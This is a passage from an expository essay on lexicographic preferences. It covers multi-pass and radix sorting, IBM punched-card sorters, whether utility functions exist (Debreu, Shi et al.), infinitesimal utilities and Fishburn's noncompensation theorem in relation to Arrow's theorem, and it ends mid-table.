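A gardener has 100 square metres to divide between vegetables and flowers, and cares about vegetables first. Only 70 square metres get enough sun for vegetables. If v is the area of vegetables and f the area of flowers, the possible plans are all pairs (v, f) with v ≥ 0, f ≥ 0, v ≤ 70 and v + f ≤ 100. There are infinitely many, so no sort could list them. Maximising v gives 70, and maximising f among the plans with v = 70 gives 30, so the best plan is (70, 30).

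The method works only if a maximum exists at each stage. If the vegetable area had to be strictly less than 70, there would be no largest v. For any plan, another would have slightly more vegetables, and the gardener would prefer it however few flowers it had, so no plan would be best. If several alternatives remain after the last stage, they have the same value on each objective, so the gardener is indifferent between them.

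### What the passes cost

Programmers often replace the separate passes with a single sort on a *combined key*, which holds all the attributes in priority order. For the flats, the key could be (−bedrooms, commute, rent). The minus sign puts flats with more bedrooms first, because the sort runs from low to high. Python compares such keys lexicographically.

Separate passes are convenient when some attributes sort in ascending order and others in descending order, and one of them, such as a name or a letter grade, cannot be negated to reverse its order. Dalke and Hettinger give a short function that takes a list of attributes with their directions and sorts on them from least to most important. They add that Python's sorting algorithm, Timsort, can do several passes efficiently because it uses any order already in the list.

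According to the Stanford notes, any method that sorts n items by comparing them needs on the order of n log n comparisons for some lists. For a million flats this is about 20 million, since log₂ 1,000,000 is roughly 20. A single sort on a combined key makes about 20 million comparisons, each of which looks at up to three attributes but stops at the first difference. Three separate sorts make about 60 million comparisons of one attribute each, so sorting on the combined key usually takes less work.

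*Counting sort* orders items without comparing them. For an attribute with r possible levels, it sets up r buckets in order, one per level. It adds each item in the list to the end of the bucket for its level, then joins the buckets together. Items with the same level enter their bucket in list order, so the sort is stable. One pass over n items takes time proportional to n + r, so d passes take time proportional to d(n + r). For a million flats and three attributes of 1000 levels each, this is about 3 million steps. A step and a comparison take different amounts of time, so the figures give only a rough idea of the time saved.

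Counting sort is wasteful when an attribute has many more levels than there are items. Sorting the five flats by rent could take 1200 buckets, nearly all of them empty. *Radix sort* instead treats each digit of the rent as an attribute, with the leftmost digit most important. Each pass then needs only ten buckets, and rents of up to four digits need four passes. Radix sort is correct for the same reason as the passes on bedrooms, commute and rent, because the usual order of numbers with the same number of digits is lexicographic. Shorter numbers need zeros added on the left.

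A larger base means fewer digits but more buckets. Numbers up to M have ⌊logᵣ M⌋ + 1 digits in base r, where the brackets mean rounding down. The Stanford notes suggest r = n as one reasonable choice, because it balances the number of buckets against the number of items. If M is at most a fixed power of n, the total time is proportional to n, which is better than any comparison sort can guarantee. But if M is as large as 2ⁿ, the time grows like n²/log n, and merge sort or quicksort is better.

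Ordinary comparison sorts are slow on long keys that begin alike, because each comparison rereads the shared beginning. The method that *Radix Sorting* calls multikey quicksort avoids most of this rereading. It picks one item and divides the list into items that are lower, equal and higher on the first attribute, then compares the second attribute only within the equal group. For N keys of length w that agree on most of their leading characters, the running time is proportional to w × 2N ln N for ordinary quicksort and wN + 2N ln N for multikey quicksort. With a million keys of 20 characters, these formulas give about 550 million for ordinary quicksort and 48 million for multikey quicksort.

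Top-down methods also do well on text. McIlroy (1993) describes three programs that sort strings from left to right, dealing them into piles by first letter and then splitting each pile by the next letter. On large jobs, all three usually ran at least twice as fast as a good quicksort.

### Punched cards and the column to sort first

Radix sorting is older than the electronic computer, and Knuth traces it to the United States census in *The Art of Computer Programming*. By 1880 the Census Bureau had more data than it could process, and it never counted the single people in that year's returns. Herman Hollerith, a young employee, designed an electric machine to read holes punched in cards, and the bureau used about 100 of them for the 1890 census.

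Hollerith's machine included a sorting box with 26 compartments. The operator put a card in a press and lowered the handle, and pins passed through the card's holes to complete electrical circuits. The lid of one compartment then sprang open, and the operator put the card in by hand. One man reportedly processed 19,071 cards in a six-and-a-half-hour working day, or about 49 a minute. Hollerith's next machine, built for the 1900 census, fed the cards automatically.

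Hollerith's patent says that two-column numbers were to be sorted "separately for each column", but does not specify whether to sort the units or the tens first. Knuth calls starting with the units "nonobvious" and supposes that an anonymous machine operator discovered it and passed it on. The first mention known to Knuth is an incidental remark by L. J. Comrie in an article published in London in 1930, forty years after Hollerith's machines processed the census. The method also appears in the earliest surviving IBM sorter manual, from 1936.

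By then sorting machines were common in offices. IBM introduced its Type 80 sorter in 1925, and 10,200 were in use by 1943, according to *Inside card sorters* (2016). The Type 80 handled 450 cards a minute. It read one column per run and dropped each card into the pocket for the digit punched there, without comparing it to other cards. The operator collected the cards from the pockets in order, from 0 to 9, and ran them through again on the next column to the left. Cards piled up in each pocket in the order they arrived, so the sort was stable.

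In the manual for its 82, 83 and 84 sorters, IBM (1962) tells operators to sort a number starting with its right-hand column. To arrange cards by state and by city within each state, operators sort the city columns first and the state columns last. IBM explains that the two fields can be treated as one long number, with the state as its leading digits.

Letters needed two runs per column because each letter was punched as two holes. One hole, in what IBM called a zone, showed whether the letter was in A to I, J to R or S to Z, and the other, a digit, gave its place in that range. Alphabetical order is therefore lexicographic within a column, with the zone more important than the digit, so operators sorted each column by digit first and then by zone.

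Programmers also used the machines for their own cards. *Radix Sorting* reports that cautious programmers punched sequence numbers in the last few columns of a program's cards, so that a machine could put them back in order if somebody dropped them.

Operators could also save runs by using the order left by an earlier job. IBM's manual gives the example of an office that needs five reports from one set of cards, grouped by the following fields.

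| Report | Fields, most important first | Columns | Runs if sorted afresh | Runs in the better sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Operation, employee | 2 + 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | Part, operation | 5 + 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | Order, part | 5 + 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | Department, order | 2 + 5 | 7 | 2 |

Preparing the reports in numerical order takes 34 runs. The sequence in the table takes 18, because the operator has just sorted the cards on each report's less important field and only needs to sort them on the new one. By the end, the cards are in lexicographic order by department, order, part, operation and employee, although no single report needed all five fields.

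Top-down sorting was also useful on these machines because it let printing start sooner. In a manual for the 83 sorter, IBM (1959) considers 20,000 cards with a two-column state code and a four-column customer code. At 1000 cards a minute, the six runs take two hours, and the accounting machine can't start printing the report until they are finished. If the operator sorts by state first, the two runs take 40 minutes. Sorting one state's cards by customer then takes at most another eight minutes if no state has more than 2000 cards. Printing can begin after 48 minutes, while the sorter works on the next state, and the total sorting time is the same.

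### Sorting without the preference

These offices put the cards in lexicographic order so that a machine could add up totals for each group. None of them preferred one department or state to another. Similarly, the tenant might sort the flats by bedrooms to make the list easier to read, then look through all five and choose C, which is third. The correctness proof establishes what order the list will be in, but not that the person who sorted it prefers the flats in that order.

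A tenant who ranks the flats D, B, C, E, A does not necessarily have a lexicographic preference. A weighted sum with weights of 0.6 for bedrooms, 0.3 for commute and 0.1 for rent gives the same ranking, using the same scores as before. A lexicographic tenant and one who uses the weighted sum would disagree about a new two-bedroom flat with a 29-minute commute and a rent of 900. The lexicographic tenant prefers it to E because the commute is one minute shorter, but the other tenant prefers E, by 25 points to 24, because saving 100 a month matters more to her than one minute.

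## Representing a lexicographic order by numbers

A *utility function* assigns a real number u(x) to each alternative x so that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling them all gives another utility function for the same preference. Any two real numbers are comparable and their order is transitive, so only a weak order can have a utility function.

Every weak order on a finite set can be represented by a utility function. The simplest method is to give each alternative the number of alternatives that rank below it. For the tenant who puts bedrooms first, then commute, then rent, the numbers run from 4 for D down to 0 for A. This method requires knowing the ranking already, but one can also calculate utilities directly from the attributes.

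### Place value

Score each attribute in whole steps, starting from 0 for its worst level. Bedrooms then score 0 or 1, commutes 0 to 2, and rents 0 to 4. Let

u = 15 × bedroom score + 5 × commute score + rent score.

| Flat | Bedroom score | Commute score | Rent score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

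The rent score is at most 4, so one step of commute, worth 5, outweighs any difference in rent. Commute and rent together contribute at most 5 × 2 + 4 = 14, so a third bedroom, worth 15, outweighs both. The formula ranks all 30 possible lists correctly and gives each a different number from 0 to 29.

In general, suppose attribute i has scores from 0 to mᵢ and a positive weight wᵢ. The weighted sum is lexicographic if each weight exceeds the largest total that all the lower attributes can contribute:

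wₖ > wₖ₊₁mₖ₊₁ + … + wₙmₙ for every k < n.

To see why, suppose x and y first differ on attribute k, where x is better. Then x gains at least wₖ on that attribute and loses at most the right-hand side of the inequality on the later ones, so its total is higher. If every list is available, the condition is also necessary. Take two alternatives that agree on every attribute before k. The first is one step better on k but has the worst level on every later attribute, while the second has the best level on every later attribute. The lexicographic rule prefers the first, and the weighted sum agrees only if the inequality holds.

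The smallest whole-number weights start at 1 for the least important attribute, and each other weight is one more than the largest total the less important attributes can contribute. Each weight therefore equals the product of the numbers of levels of the less important attributes, which gives 5 for commute and 3 × 5 = 15 for bedrooms. Hours, minutes and seconds work the same way, with weights of 3600, 60 and 1. Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli (2019), in *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference*, describe this as a number system whose base changes from one digit to the next. They credit the idea to Kohli and Jedidi's *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* (2007), which gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a linear utility function to represent a lexicographic rule over discrete attributes.

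For yes/no attributes, every score is 0 or 1. With three attributes, if the last weight is 1, the second must exceed 1 and the first must exceed the sum of the other two. The smallest whole numbers that work are 4, 2 and 1, so the utility is the list of answers read as a binary number. Kohli and colleagues use 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which are the same weights on a different scale.

### A weighted sum that copies the ranking

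The place-value formula can also be written like the earlier weighted sum, with scores from 0 to 100 and weights that add up to 1. The weights are then 15/29, 10/29 and 4/29, or about 0.52, 0.34 and 0.14, none of which looks extreme. They make ten minutes of commuting worth 500 a month and a third bedroom worth 1500. But the rents in the table differ by at most 400, so no saving on rent can make up for a longer commute or a missing bedroom.

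A weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic ranking exactly on a finite set, so no choice among the 30 lists could show whether the tenant refuses trade-offs or accepts them at these rates.

The weighted sum can stop matching the lexicographic order when new levels are added. The earlier two-bedroom flat at 900 with a 29-minute commute, which the lexicographic tenant prefers to E, scores 5 × 1.1 + 3 = 8.5, against 9 for E. A new set of scores and weights would fix this, but the weights have to grow as measurement becomes finer. If commutes from 20 to 40 minutes are timed to the minute, there are 21 levels, and the weight on bedrooms has to be 105 when the weight on rent is 1. If they are timed to the second, there are 1201 levels, and the weight on bedrooms has to be 6005.

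### Sets that can be listed

A set is *countable* if its members can be arranged in a list, possibly an endless one, that reaches each member after finitely many steps. The whole numbers and the rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers) are both countable. A utility function exists on a countable set even where place value fails. Place value can fail because, if a lower attribute has scores 0, 1, 2, … without end, no weight on a higher attribute exceeds everything the lower one can contribute.

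Dean proves this in *Utility Maximization 2* by going down the list and giving each alternative a number that ranks it correctly against those already numbered. With the flats in alphabetical order, A might get 0 and B 1. C ranks between them, so it gets 1/2. D ranks above B and gets 2, and E ranks between A and C and gets 1/4. Earlier numbers never have to change, because there is always another real number between any two different ones.

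### Debreu's impossibility proof

In 1954 Debreu showed that no utility function exists for a lexicographic preference over two attributes that can each take any real value. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, give the proof for pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, with higher numbers better on both attributes.

1. Suppose that a utility function u exists. For each level t of the first attribute, (t, 1) is better than (t, 0), so u(t, 1) > u(t, 0). Let Iₜ be the open interval between these two utilities.
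2. If t < s, then (s, 0) is better than (t, 1), because it is better on the first attribute. So u(s, 0) > u(t, 1), and the whole of Iₛ lies above Iₜ. Intervals for different levels therefore never overlap.
3. Every interval on the real line contains a rational number. Fix a list of the rationals, and for each t choose the first one on the list that lies in Iₜ. Since the intervals don't overlap, different levels get different rationals.
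4. The levels of the first attribute can now be listed in the order of their rationals. But the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be listed, so u does not exist.

The last step uses a famous argument by the mathematician Georg Cantor. Take any list of numbers between 0 and 1, written as decimals. Build a new number whose nth digit is 5, unless the nth number on the list has a 5 in that place, in which case it is 4. The new number differs from every number on the list in at least one digit, so the list is incomplete. (Some numbers have two decimal forms, such as 0.5 and 0.4999…, but a number made only of 4s and 5s has just one.)

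The proof doesn't assume that u is continuous or has any particular formula. It also shows that completeness and transitivity don't guarantee a utility function, although some textbooks have said they do. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, finds this mistake in the finance literature and gives Fama and Miller as an example.

The same argument covers some preferences that involve trade-offs. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, considers a preference that ranks alternatives by a function f of both attributes and breaks ties by another function g. In one example, f is the sum of two amounts and g is their product divided by their sum. If the amounts are two people's incomes, this preference ranks by total income and breaks ties by equality, because for a given total the product is largest when the incomes are equal. Each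 total needs its own interval of utilities because it can be divided more or less equally, and there are uncountably many totals.

### The shortage of intervals

Mandler shows that a preference can strictly rank every pair of points in the plane and still have a utility function. Cantor had already found ways to give every point of the plane its own real number. The failure is therefore not due to the number of distinctions a utility function would have to make, an explanation Mandler finds in textbooks.

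One such preference ranks bundles of two goods by yes/no tests of the form "at least r of this good", with one test for each good and each rational number r. There are countably many tests, so they can be arranged in a list and applied lexicographically. Any two different bundles contain different amounts of some good, and some rational r separates the two amounts, so no two bundles tie. A bundle's utility is the sum of 1/3ᵏ over every test k that it passes. This works because 1/3ᵏ is twice the sum of all the later weights. The weights 1/2ᵏ can fail on an infinite list of tests because each one only equals the sum of all the later ones. Passing only the first test would then give the same utility as failing only the first.

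A lexicographic preference over two real-valued attributes is harder to represent because each level of the first attribute needs its own interval of numbers. There are uncountably many levels, but only countably many non-overlapping intervals fit on the real line.

### Continuity

In Dean's definition, a preference is *continuous* if x ≽ y whenever xₙ approaches x, yₙ approaches y, and xₙ ≽ yₙ for every n. A lexicographic preference over two real-valued attributes is not continuous. For every n, (1/n, 0) is better than (0, 1) because 1/n > 0. But as n grows, (1/n, 0) approaches (0, 0), which is worse than (0, 1) because the two tie on the first attribute and (0, 1) is higher on the second. Goswami and colleagues use a weaker condition, mild continuity, which applies only to pairs that differ on every attribute.

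Any preference with a continuous utility function is continuous. Dean also proves that every continuous weak order on a convex set of lists of real numbers has a utility function. (A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.) For preferences over the whole plane, we can first assign utilities v(z) between −1 and 1 to the points z with rational coordinates, because there are countably many of them. We then define u(x) as the least upper bound of v(z) over all the rational points z that x is at least as good as. If x ≻ y, continuity guarantees that some rational points rank between them, which makes u(x) larger than u(y).

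Under the lexicographic preference, two points may have no rational point ranked between them. Every point ranked between (√2, 0) and (√2, 1) has first coordinate √2, which is irrational, so the formula gives those two points the same utility.

Gorno and Monteiro explain Debreu's general condition, which does not mention continuity. A weak order has a utility function if and only if there is a countable set Z such that, whenever x ≻ y, some z in Z satisfies x ≽ z ≽ y. For the lexicographic preference, Z would need a separate member for every level of the first attribute, so it could not be countable.

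### The exact condition for lexicographic preferences

Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020) prove in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences* that a lexicographic preference has a utility function if and only if every attribute except the least important has at most countably many levels. They assume that every combination of levels is an alternative, that each attribute has at least two levels, and that each attribute's own ranking has a utility function. Levels between which the person is indifferent count as one.

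| More important attribute | Less important attribute | Utility function? |
|---|---|---|
| Any rational number | Any real number | Yes |
| Any real number | Two levels | No |
| Any real number | Any rational number | No |
| Any real number, rounded down to a whole number | Any real number | Yes |

Take the rational-then-real case first. List the rationals as q₁, q₂, q₃, … and give qₖ an interval of length 1/2ᵏ. The lengths add up to 1, so all the intervals fit between 0 and 1, in the same order as the rationals themselves. The second attribute then determines the position within the interval. Written out, a slightly simplified version of Shi and colleagues' utility function is

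u(qₖ, x) = (sum of 1/2ʲ over all j with qⱼ < qₖ) + (1/2ᵏ) × eˣ/(1 + eˣ).

The sum is the bottom of the interval for qₖ. The fraction eˣ/(1 + eˣ) rises from near 0 to near 1 as x increases, so utility increases with x but never reaches the next interval.

This preference has a utility function even though it fails the continuity test with (1/n, 0) and (0, 1), which applies here because 1/n and 0 are rational. A preference can therefore have a utility function without being continuous, but that function must then be discontinuous.

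Debreu's proof applies unchanged when the first attribute is real and the second is binary, because it uses only the levels 0 and 1 of the second attribute. Knoblauch (2003) shows the same result in *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences* using Debreu's general condition. Nothing ranks strictly between (t, 0) and (t, 1), so Z must contain one of them for every t.

Whether a utility function exists can therefore depend on the order of the attributes. Suppose a tenant cares about floor area, which can be any positive real number, and whether a flat has a balcony. A utility function can represent her preferences if the balcony comes first, but not if floor area comes first, unless she counts only whole square metres.

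The same two arguments prove the general result for finitely many attributes. If every attribute except the last has countably many levels, there are countably many combinations of those levels, so each combination can have its own interval, and the last attribute determines the position within it. If an earlier attribute has uncountably many levels, Debreu's proof applies to alternatives that differ only in that attribute and the next.

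Shi and colleagues find that if the sequence of attributes is endless, all of them must have countably many levels, because none is least important. The theorem also assumes that every combination of levels is available. If the only alternatives were the pairs (t, t), t itself would be a utility function.

### Lists of utilities and yes/no tests

In 1960 the economist John Chipman proposed representing a preference by an ordered list of utility functions instead of a single one. The first function that gives two alternatives different values determines which is better. According to Mandler, Chipman showed that every complete and transitive preference has such a representation, though the list may have to be infinite. A lexicographic preference over n real-valued attributes needs only n functions, uᵢ(x) = xᵢ, which do little more than restate the rule.

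The number of functions on a list is also a poor measure of a preference's complexity, because one utility function can make uncountably many distinctions. Mandler instead counts the yes/no criteria needed to produce the preference when applied lexicographically. The five flats needed three. In general, the minimum for a preference with n groups of tied alternatives is log₂ n criteria, rounded up, so a million groups need only 20, although they form about 500 billion pairs.

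If a preference has a utility function u, one infinite list of tests is enough, even if there are uncountably many groups. For each rational number r, the list includes the test "is u(x) at least r?" If two alternatives have different utilities, some test separates them, and only finitely many tests come before it.

A lexicographic preference over two real-valued attributes needs two endless lists of yes/no tests, with all the tests on the first attribute before any on the second. Mandler counts this as concise, since the tests are countable and the alternatives are not. But comparing two alternatives that tie on the first attribute would require infinitely many tests before reaching the second, and Mandler calls such a procedure infeasible. Merging the two lists into one would produce a different preference, because he proves that any preference produced by a single endless list has a utility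 function, and this lexicographic preference has none.

### Infinitesimal utilities

Another approach is to keep one number per alternative but use a larger number system. An *infinitesimal* is a positive number ε that is smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. No real number has this property, but there are larger systems that contain such numbers and still obey the ordinary laws of arithmetic. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, represents the lexicographic preference over two real-valued attributes by

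u(r, s) = r + εs.

If r is greater than r′, then (r, s) has higher utility than (r′, s′), because r − r′ is a positive real number and ε(s′ − s) is at most infinitesimal, however large s′ is. For example, (2, 0) has utility 2, and (1, 1,000,000) has utility 1 + 1,000,000ε, which is less than 2. If r = r′, the alternative with the larger s has the higher utility because ε is positive. For three attributes the formula becomes r + εs + ε²t, and each further attribute adds a term with the next power of ε.

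Rizza obtains such a number system from the compactness theorem of logic. The construction starts with all the true statements about the real numbers and adds, for each real number, the requirement that a new number c be greater than it. Any finite collection of these statements and requirements holds in the real numbers if c is large enough. By the compactness theorem, some number system then satisfies all of them at once. In that system, 1/c is an infinitesimal.

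Infinitesimal utilities extend the place-value method, in which the weight on bedrooms had to grow without limit relative to the weight on rent as measurement became finer. With infinitesimal utilities, the more important attribute's weight is infinitely many times the other's. On any finite set of alternatives, replacing the infinitesimal ε with a small enough positive real number gives the same ranking, so we could not tell from a finite record of choices that someone's utilities are infinitesimal.

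The two substitutes are closely related. In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, Pedersen and Alexander (2025) use series in powers of ε, such as 3 + 2ε − 5ε², as utilities, and compare two series by the first coefficient on which they differ. Each utility is in effect a list of real numbers, compared lexicographically. Pedersen and Alexander prove that complete preferences over gambles have an expected utility of this kind if the preferences meet a consistency condition called coherence.

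### Whether a reasonable preference needs a utility function

Knoblauch reports an argument that reasonable people cannot have lexicographic preferences, because a reasonable preference should have a utility function. She replies that the argument does not work for groups. She describes a team of executives, each with a utility function. The top executive chooses between two alternatives unless she is indifferent, in which case she passes the decision to her second in command, and so on down the team.

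Suppose the team is choosing a factory design. The top executive cares only about emissions, her deputy cares only about cost, and both quantities can take any positive real value. Each executive has a utility function. The team's preference is lexicographic and no single utility function can represent it, but it has a Chipman representation, which lists the executives' utility functions in order of rank.

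Knoblauch also mentions voting, which can give a group cyclic preferences even if every member has a utility function. This example supports her reply less well, because many people would call cyclic preferences unreasonable even when a reasonable procedure produces them. The executives' preference is complete and transitive, so the only objection to it is that no utility function represents it.

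Knoblauch offers her reply only for groups, but the executives' case also weakens the argument about individuals. A manager working alone could compare emissions first and break ties by cost, and her ranking of the designs would match the team's. Anyone who calls the manager's preference unreasonable but accepts the team's has to explain the difference.

The argument also makes reasonableness depend on how finely the attributes are measured. A tenant who puts rent first and commute second has a utility function if rents are in whole pennies, but not if they can be any real number. Her attitude to rent and commuting is the same in both cases, so if it is unreasonable to accept an extra hour's travel to save a penny, it is unreasonable in both.

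## The axioms that single out lexicographic preference

Some lexicographic preferences have a utility function and some preferences that involve trade-offs have none, so whether a utility function exists can't show whether a preference is lexicographic. In 1975 Fishburn published a set of *axioms*, or conditions on a preference, that identify lexicographic preferences. None of them refers to a priority order, but any preference that satisfies them all must have one. Fishburn's *Noncompensatory Preferences* (1976) develops the theory more fully.

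### Noncompensation

The main axiom, *noncompensation*, requires a preference to depend only on which attributes favour each alternative, never on by how much. To state it exactly, let P(x, y) be the set of attributes on which x has a better level than y. For flats C and B, P(C, B) = {commute, rent} and P(B, C) = {bedrooms}. A preference is noncompensatory if, for all alternatives x, y, z and w,

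if P(x, y) = P(z, w) and P(y, x) = P(w, z), then x ≻ y if and only if z ≻ w.

A noncompensatory tenant who prefers B to C must prefer a flat with more bedrooms to any flat that is closer and cheaper, whether the second flat is closer by a minute or by an hour.

The earlier weighted sum, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, breaks this condition. C scores 45 points and B scores 40, so C ranks above B. But B ranks above a two-bedroom flat with a 39-minute commute and a rent of 1190, which scores 2.25. The ranking reverses even though bedrooms favour B and commute and rent favour the other flat in both comparisons.

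Fishburn infers which levels of an attribute are better from the preferences between alternatives. One level is better than another if switching to it improves an alternative whatever its levels on the other attributes. Suppose a tenant likes a balcony on an upper floor but not on the ground floor, where she worries about burglars. Neither having a balcony nor lacking one is better in Fishburn's sense, so noncompensation would make her indifferent between two flats that differ only in the balcony. She isn't indifferent, so her preference violates noncompensation.

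Under noncompensation, several attributes together can still make up for another. For example, a tenant who prefers whichever flat is better on more attributes has a noncompensatory preference, and she prefers C to B because C is better on two attributes and B on only one. Fishburn points out that one attribute can outweigh each of two others separately but be outweighed by the two combined.

A noncompensatory preference is therefore determined by how it compares groups of attributes. Let S and T be two groups with no attribute in common. Suppose alternative x is better than alternative y on exactly the attributes in S, and y is better than x on exactly those in T. If x is always preferred to y in such cases, S *outweighs* T. If they always tie, S and T *balance*.

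### Fishburn's theorem

Suppose that every combination of levels is an alternative and that a preference meets three conditions:

1. It is a weak order.
2. It is noncompensatory.
3. Each attribute i has at least three strictly ranked levels, with aᵢ better than bᵢ and bᵢ better than cᵢ.

Then the preference is lexicographic. The conditions do not determine which attribute comes first, since all six priority orders for the flats satisfy them.

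The third condition also guarantees that every attribute matters. It rules out the preference of a tenant who cares only about bedrooms, which is a noncompensatory weak order but has only one attribute in its priority order.

To follow the proof, suppose flats have one, two or three bedrooms, commutes of 20, 30 or 40 minutes, and rents of 800, 900 or 1000, with all 27 combinations available. The preference must agree with dominance. If x dominates y, we can turn y into x by changing one attribute at a time. No change makes the flat worse and at least one makes it better, so x ≻ y by transitivity.

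### Why no two groups can balance

The central step is to show that two non-empty groups of attributes never balance. Suppose commute and rent did balance, and consider three two-bedroom flats.

| Flat | Commute | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| x | 30 | 800 |
| y | 20 | 1000 |
| z | 40 | 900 |

Flat y is closer than x, but x is cheaper, so x ∼ y. Flat y is also closer than z, but z is cheaper, so y ∼ z. Indifference is transitive in a weak order, so x ∼ z. But x is both closer and cheaper than z, so x ≻ z, which contradicts x ∼ z.

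The same argument works for any two groups S and T. Give the alternatives these levels, with c on all other attributes:

| Alternative | Attributes in S | Attributes in T |
|---|---|---|
| x | b | a |
| y | a | c |
| z | c | b |

If S and T balanced each other, x would tie with y and y with z, although x is better than z on every attribute in both groups. Three levels are necessary because x must be worse than y but better than z on S.

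Fishburn calls a preference *decisive* if two alternatives tie only when no attribute favours either of them. A preference that meets the three conditions is provably decisive.

### From pairs of attributes to a priority order

The preference is also *superadditive*. If a group of attributes S outweighs a group T, and S′ outweighs T′, then S and S′ together outweigh T and T′ together, as long as no attribute is on both sides. S and S′ may overlap or be the same group. For example, if bedrooms outweigh commute, and bedrooms outweigh rent, then bedrooms outweigh commute and rent combined.

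| Flat | Bedrooms | Commute | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 30 | 900 |
| y | 2 | 20 | 900 |
| z | 1 | 20 | 800 |

The tenant prefers x to y because bedrooms outweigh commute and the rents are equal. She prefers y to z because bedrooms outweigh rent and the commutes are equal. By transitivity, she prefers x to z, although z is closer and cheaper.

Flat x has two more bedrooms than z, one to offset each of z's advantages. But under noncompensation, the size of the difference doesn't matter, so one extra bedroom must also be enough. Fishburn's general proof uses three levels in the same way for any groups of attributes.

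The priority order now follows in three steps.

1. Since the preference is decisive, one of any two attributes outweighs the other.
2. These verdicts cannot form a cycle. Suppose bedrooms outweighed commute, commute outweighed rent, and rent outweighed bedrooms. Then the flats (3, 30, 900), (2, 20, 900) and (2, 30, 800) would form a cycle too, which a weak order does not allow. So the attributes have a linear order, and this is the priority order.
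3. Take any two alternatives, and let k be the highest-priority attribute that favours either of them. Suppose it favours x over y. Attribute k outweighs each attribute that favours y, so by superadditivity it outweighs them all together. Any other attributes that favour x only add to its side. Therefore x ≻ y.

Fishburn also proves that a noncompensatory preference is lexicographic if and only if it is decisive and superadditive and its comparisons between groups of attributes contain no cycle. This result requires neither three levels nor a weak order, so it covers yes/no attributes and people whose preferences among the levels of a single attribute are circular.

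### What happens without each condition

If each attribute has only two levels, a preference can satisfy the remaining conditions without being lexicographic. Suppose flats differ only in whether they have a balcony, a garage and a garden, and a tenant prefers flats with more of these features. Ranking flats by the number of features gives a weak order. The preference is noncompensatory because the only possible difference on each attribute is between having the feature and lacking it. But a flat with only a balcony ties with a flat with only a garage, so the preference is not lexicographic.

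The theorem's conclusion can also fail for two-level attributes when there are no ties. If a balcony is worth 4 points, a garage 3 and a garden 2, no two combinations have the same total, so the preference is decisive. A balcony outweighs either a garage or a garden alone, but a garage and a garden together are worth 5 points and outweigh the balcony. Every weighted sum is noncompensatory when each attribute has two levels.

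Suppose the tenant prefers whichever of two alternatives is better on more attributes. This preference stops being a weak order once there are three levels. For example, suppose the tenant compares three alternatives, with levels numbered from 0 (worst) to 2 (best).

| Alternative | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| z | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A person may prefer x to y because x is better on attributes 1 and 2, y to z because y is better on 1 and 3, and z to x because z is better on 2 and 3. This preference is noncompensatory and complete, but it contains a cycle.

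Dominance is also noncompensatory, but it is not a weak order, as we saw in the example of the flats. Fishburn shows that a transitive strict preference is enough for the theorem if we assume decisiveness separately. Dominance is not decisive, so this version of the theorem excludes it too.

### Attributes as voters

The theorem is closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting. Arrow considered rules that turn voters' rankings of at least three candidates into a group ranking, which must be a weak order whatever the voters' rankings are. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) explains that every such rule that satisfies Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives is dictatorial, meaning that the group always adopts one particular voter's strict preferences. Pareto optimality means that if all voters prefer x to y, so does the group. Independence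 means that the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks those two.

| Voting | Preference over attributes |
|---|---|
| Voter | Attribute |
| Candidate | Alternative |
| A voter's ranking of the candidates | The ranking of the alternatives by one attribute |
| Pareto optimality | Agreement with dominance |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Noncompensation |
| Dictator | Most important attribute |

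Arrow's theorem is about a rule applied to many possible elections, while Fishburn's is about a single preference over many alternatives. With three levels per attribute, three alternatives can represent any set of voters' rankings of three candidates, with each attribute representing one voter. If voter 1 ranks x first, y second and z third, then x, y and z have levels 2, 1 and 0 on attribute 1. With only two levels, no attribute could rank all three strictly.

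Independence applies only to how a rule treats the same two candidates in different elections. Noncompensation is stricter in one respect, because it also requires the same verdict for different pairs of alternatives that have the same pattern of advantages.

Arrow's theorem doesn't specify how to rank alternatives that tie on the most important attribute, the dictator. Noncompensation still applies to these alternatives, so a second attribute determines their order, a third determines the order of any that still tie, and so on. Fishburn called this a "hierarchy of dictators".

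According to Goswami and colleagues, Fishburn's 1975 proof starts with a smallest "decisive" group of attributes, meaning one that overrides all the other attributes, and shows that it has only one member. (This is a different sense of "decisive" from a preference without ties.) The usual argument for Arrow's theorem carries over. Suppose a smallest decisive group had at least two members. Split it into S and T, let U be all the other attributes, and give x, y and z the levels in the table above, with S, T and U in place of attributes 1, 2 and 3.

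- S and T together outweigh U, so x ≻ y.
- If T outweighs all the other attributes, then T is a smaller decisive group. If not, then y ≽ z, because only T favours z over y.
- In the second case x ≻ z, although only S favours x over z. So S outweighs all the other attributes and is a smaller decisive group.

Either way, the original group was not the smallest.

Mitra and Sen published another proof in 2014. Goswami and colleagues explain that it identifies an "extremely pivotal" attribute, just as the economist John Geanakoplos identified an extremely pivotal voter in a 2005 proof of Arrow's theorem. The proof starts with an alternative that is worse than another on every attribute and makes it better on one attribute at a time. The alternative is ranked below the other at first and above it by the end. The pivotal attribute, k, is the one whose change first makes the alternative at least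 as good as the other. Let L be the attributes changed before k and R those changed after it.

Just before the change, k and R together outweigh L. Just after it, L and k together outweigh or balance R. Now compare three alternatives with these levels:

| Alternative | L | k | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| v | 2 | 1 | 0 |
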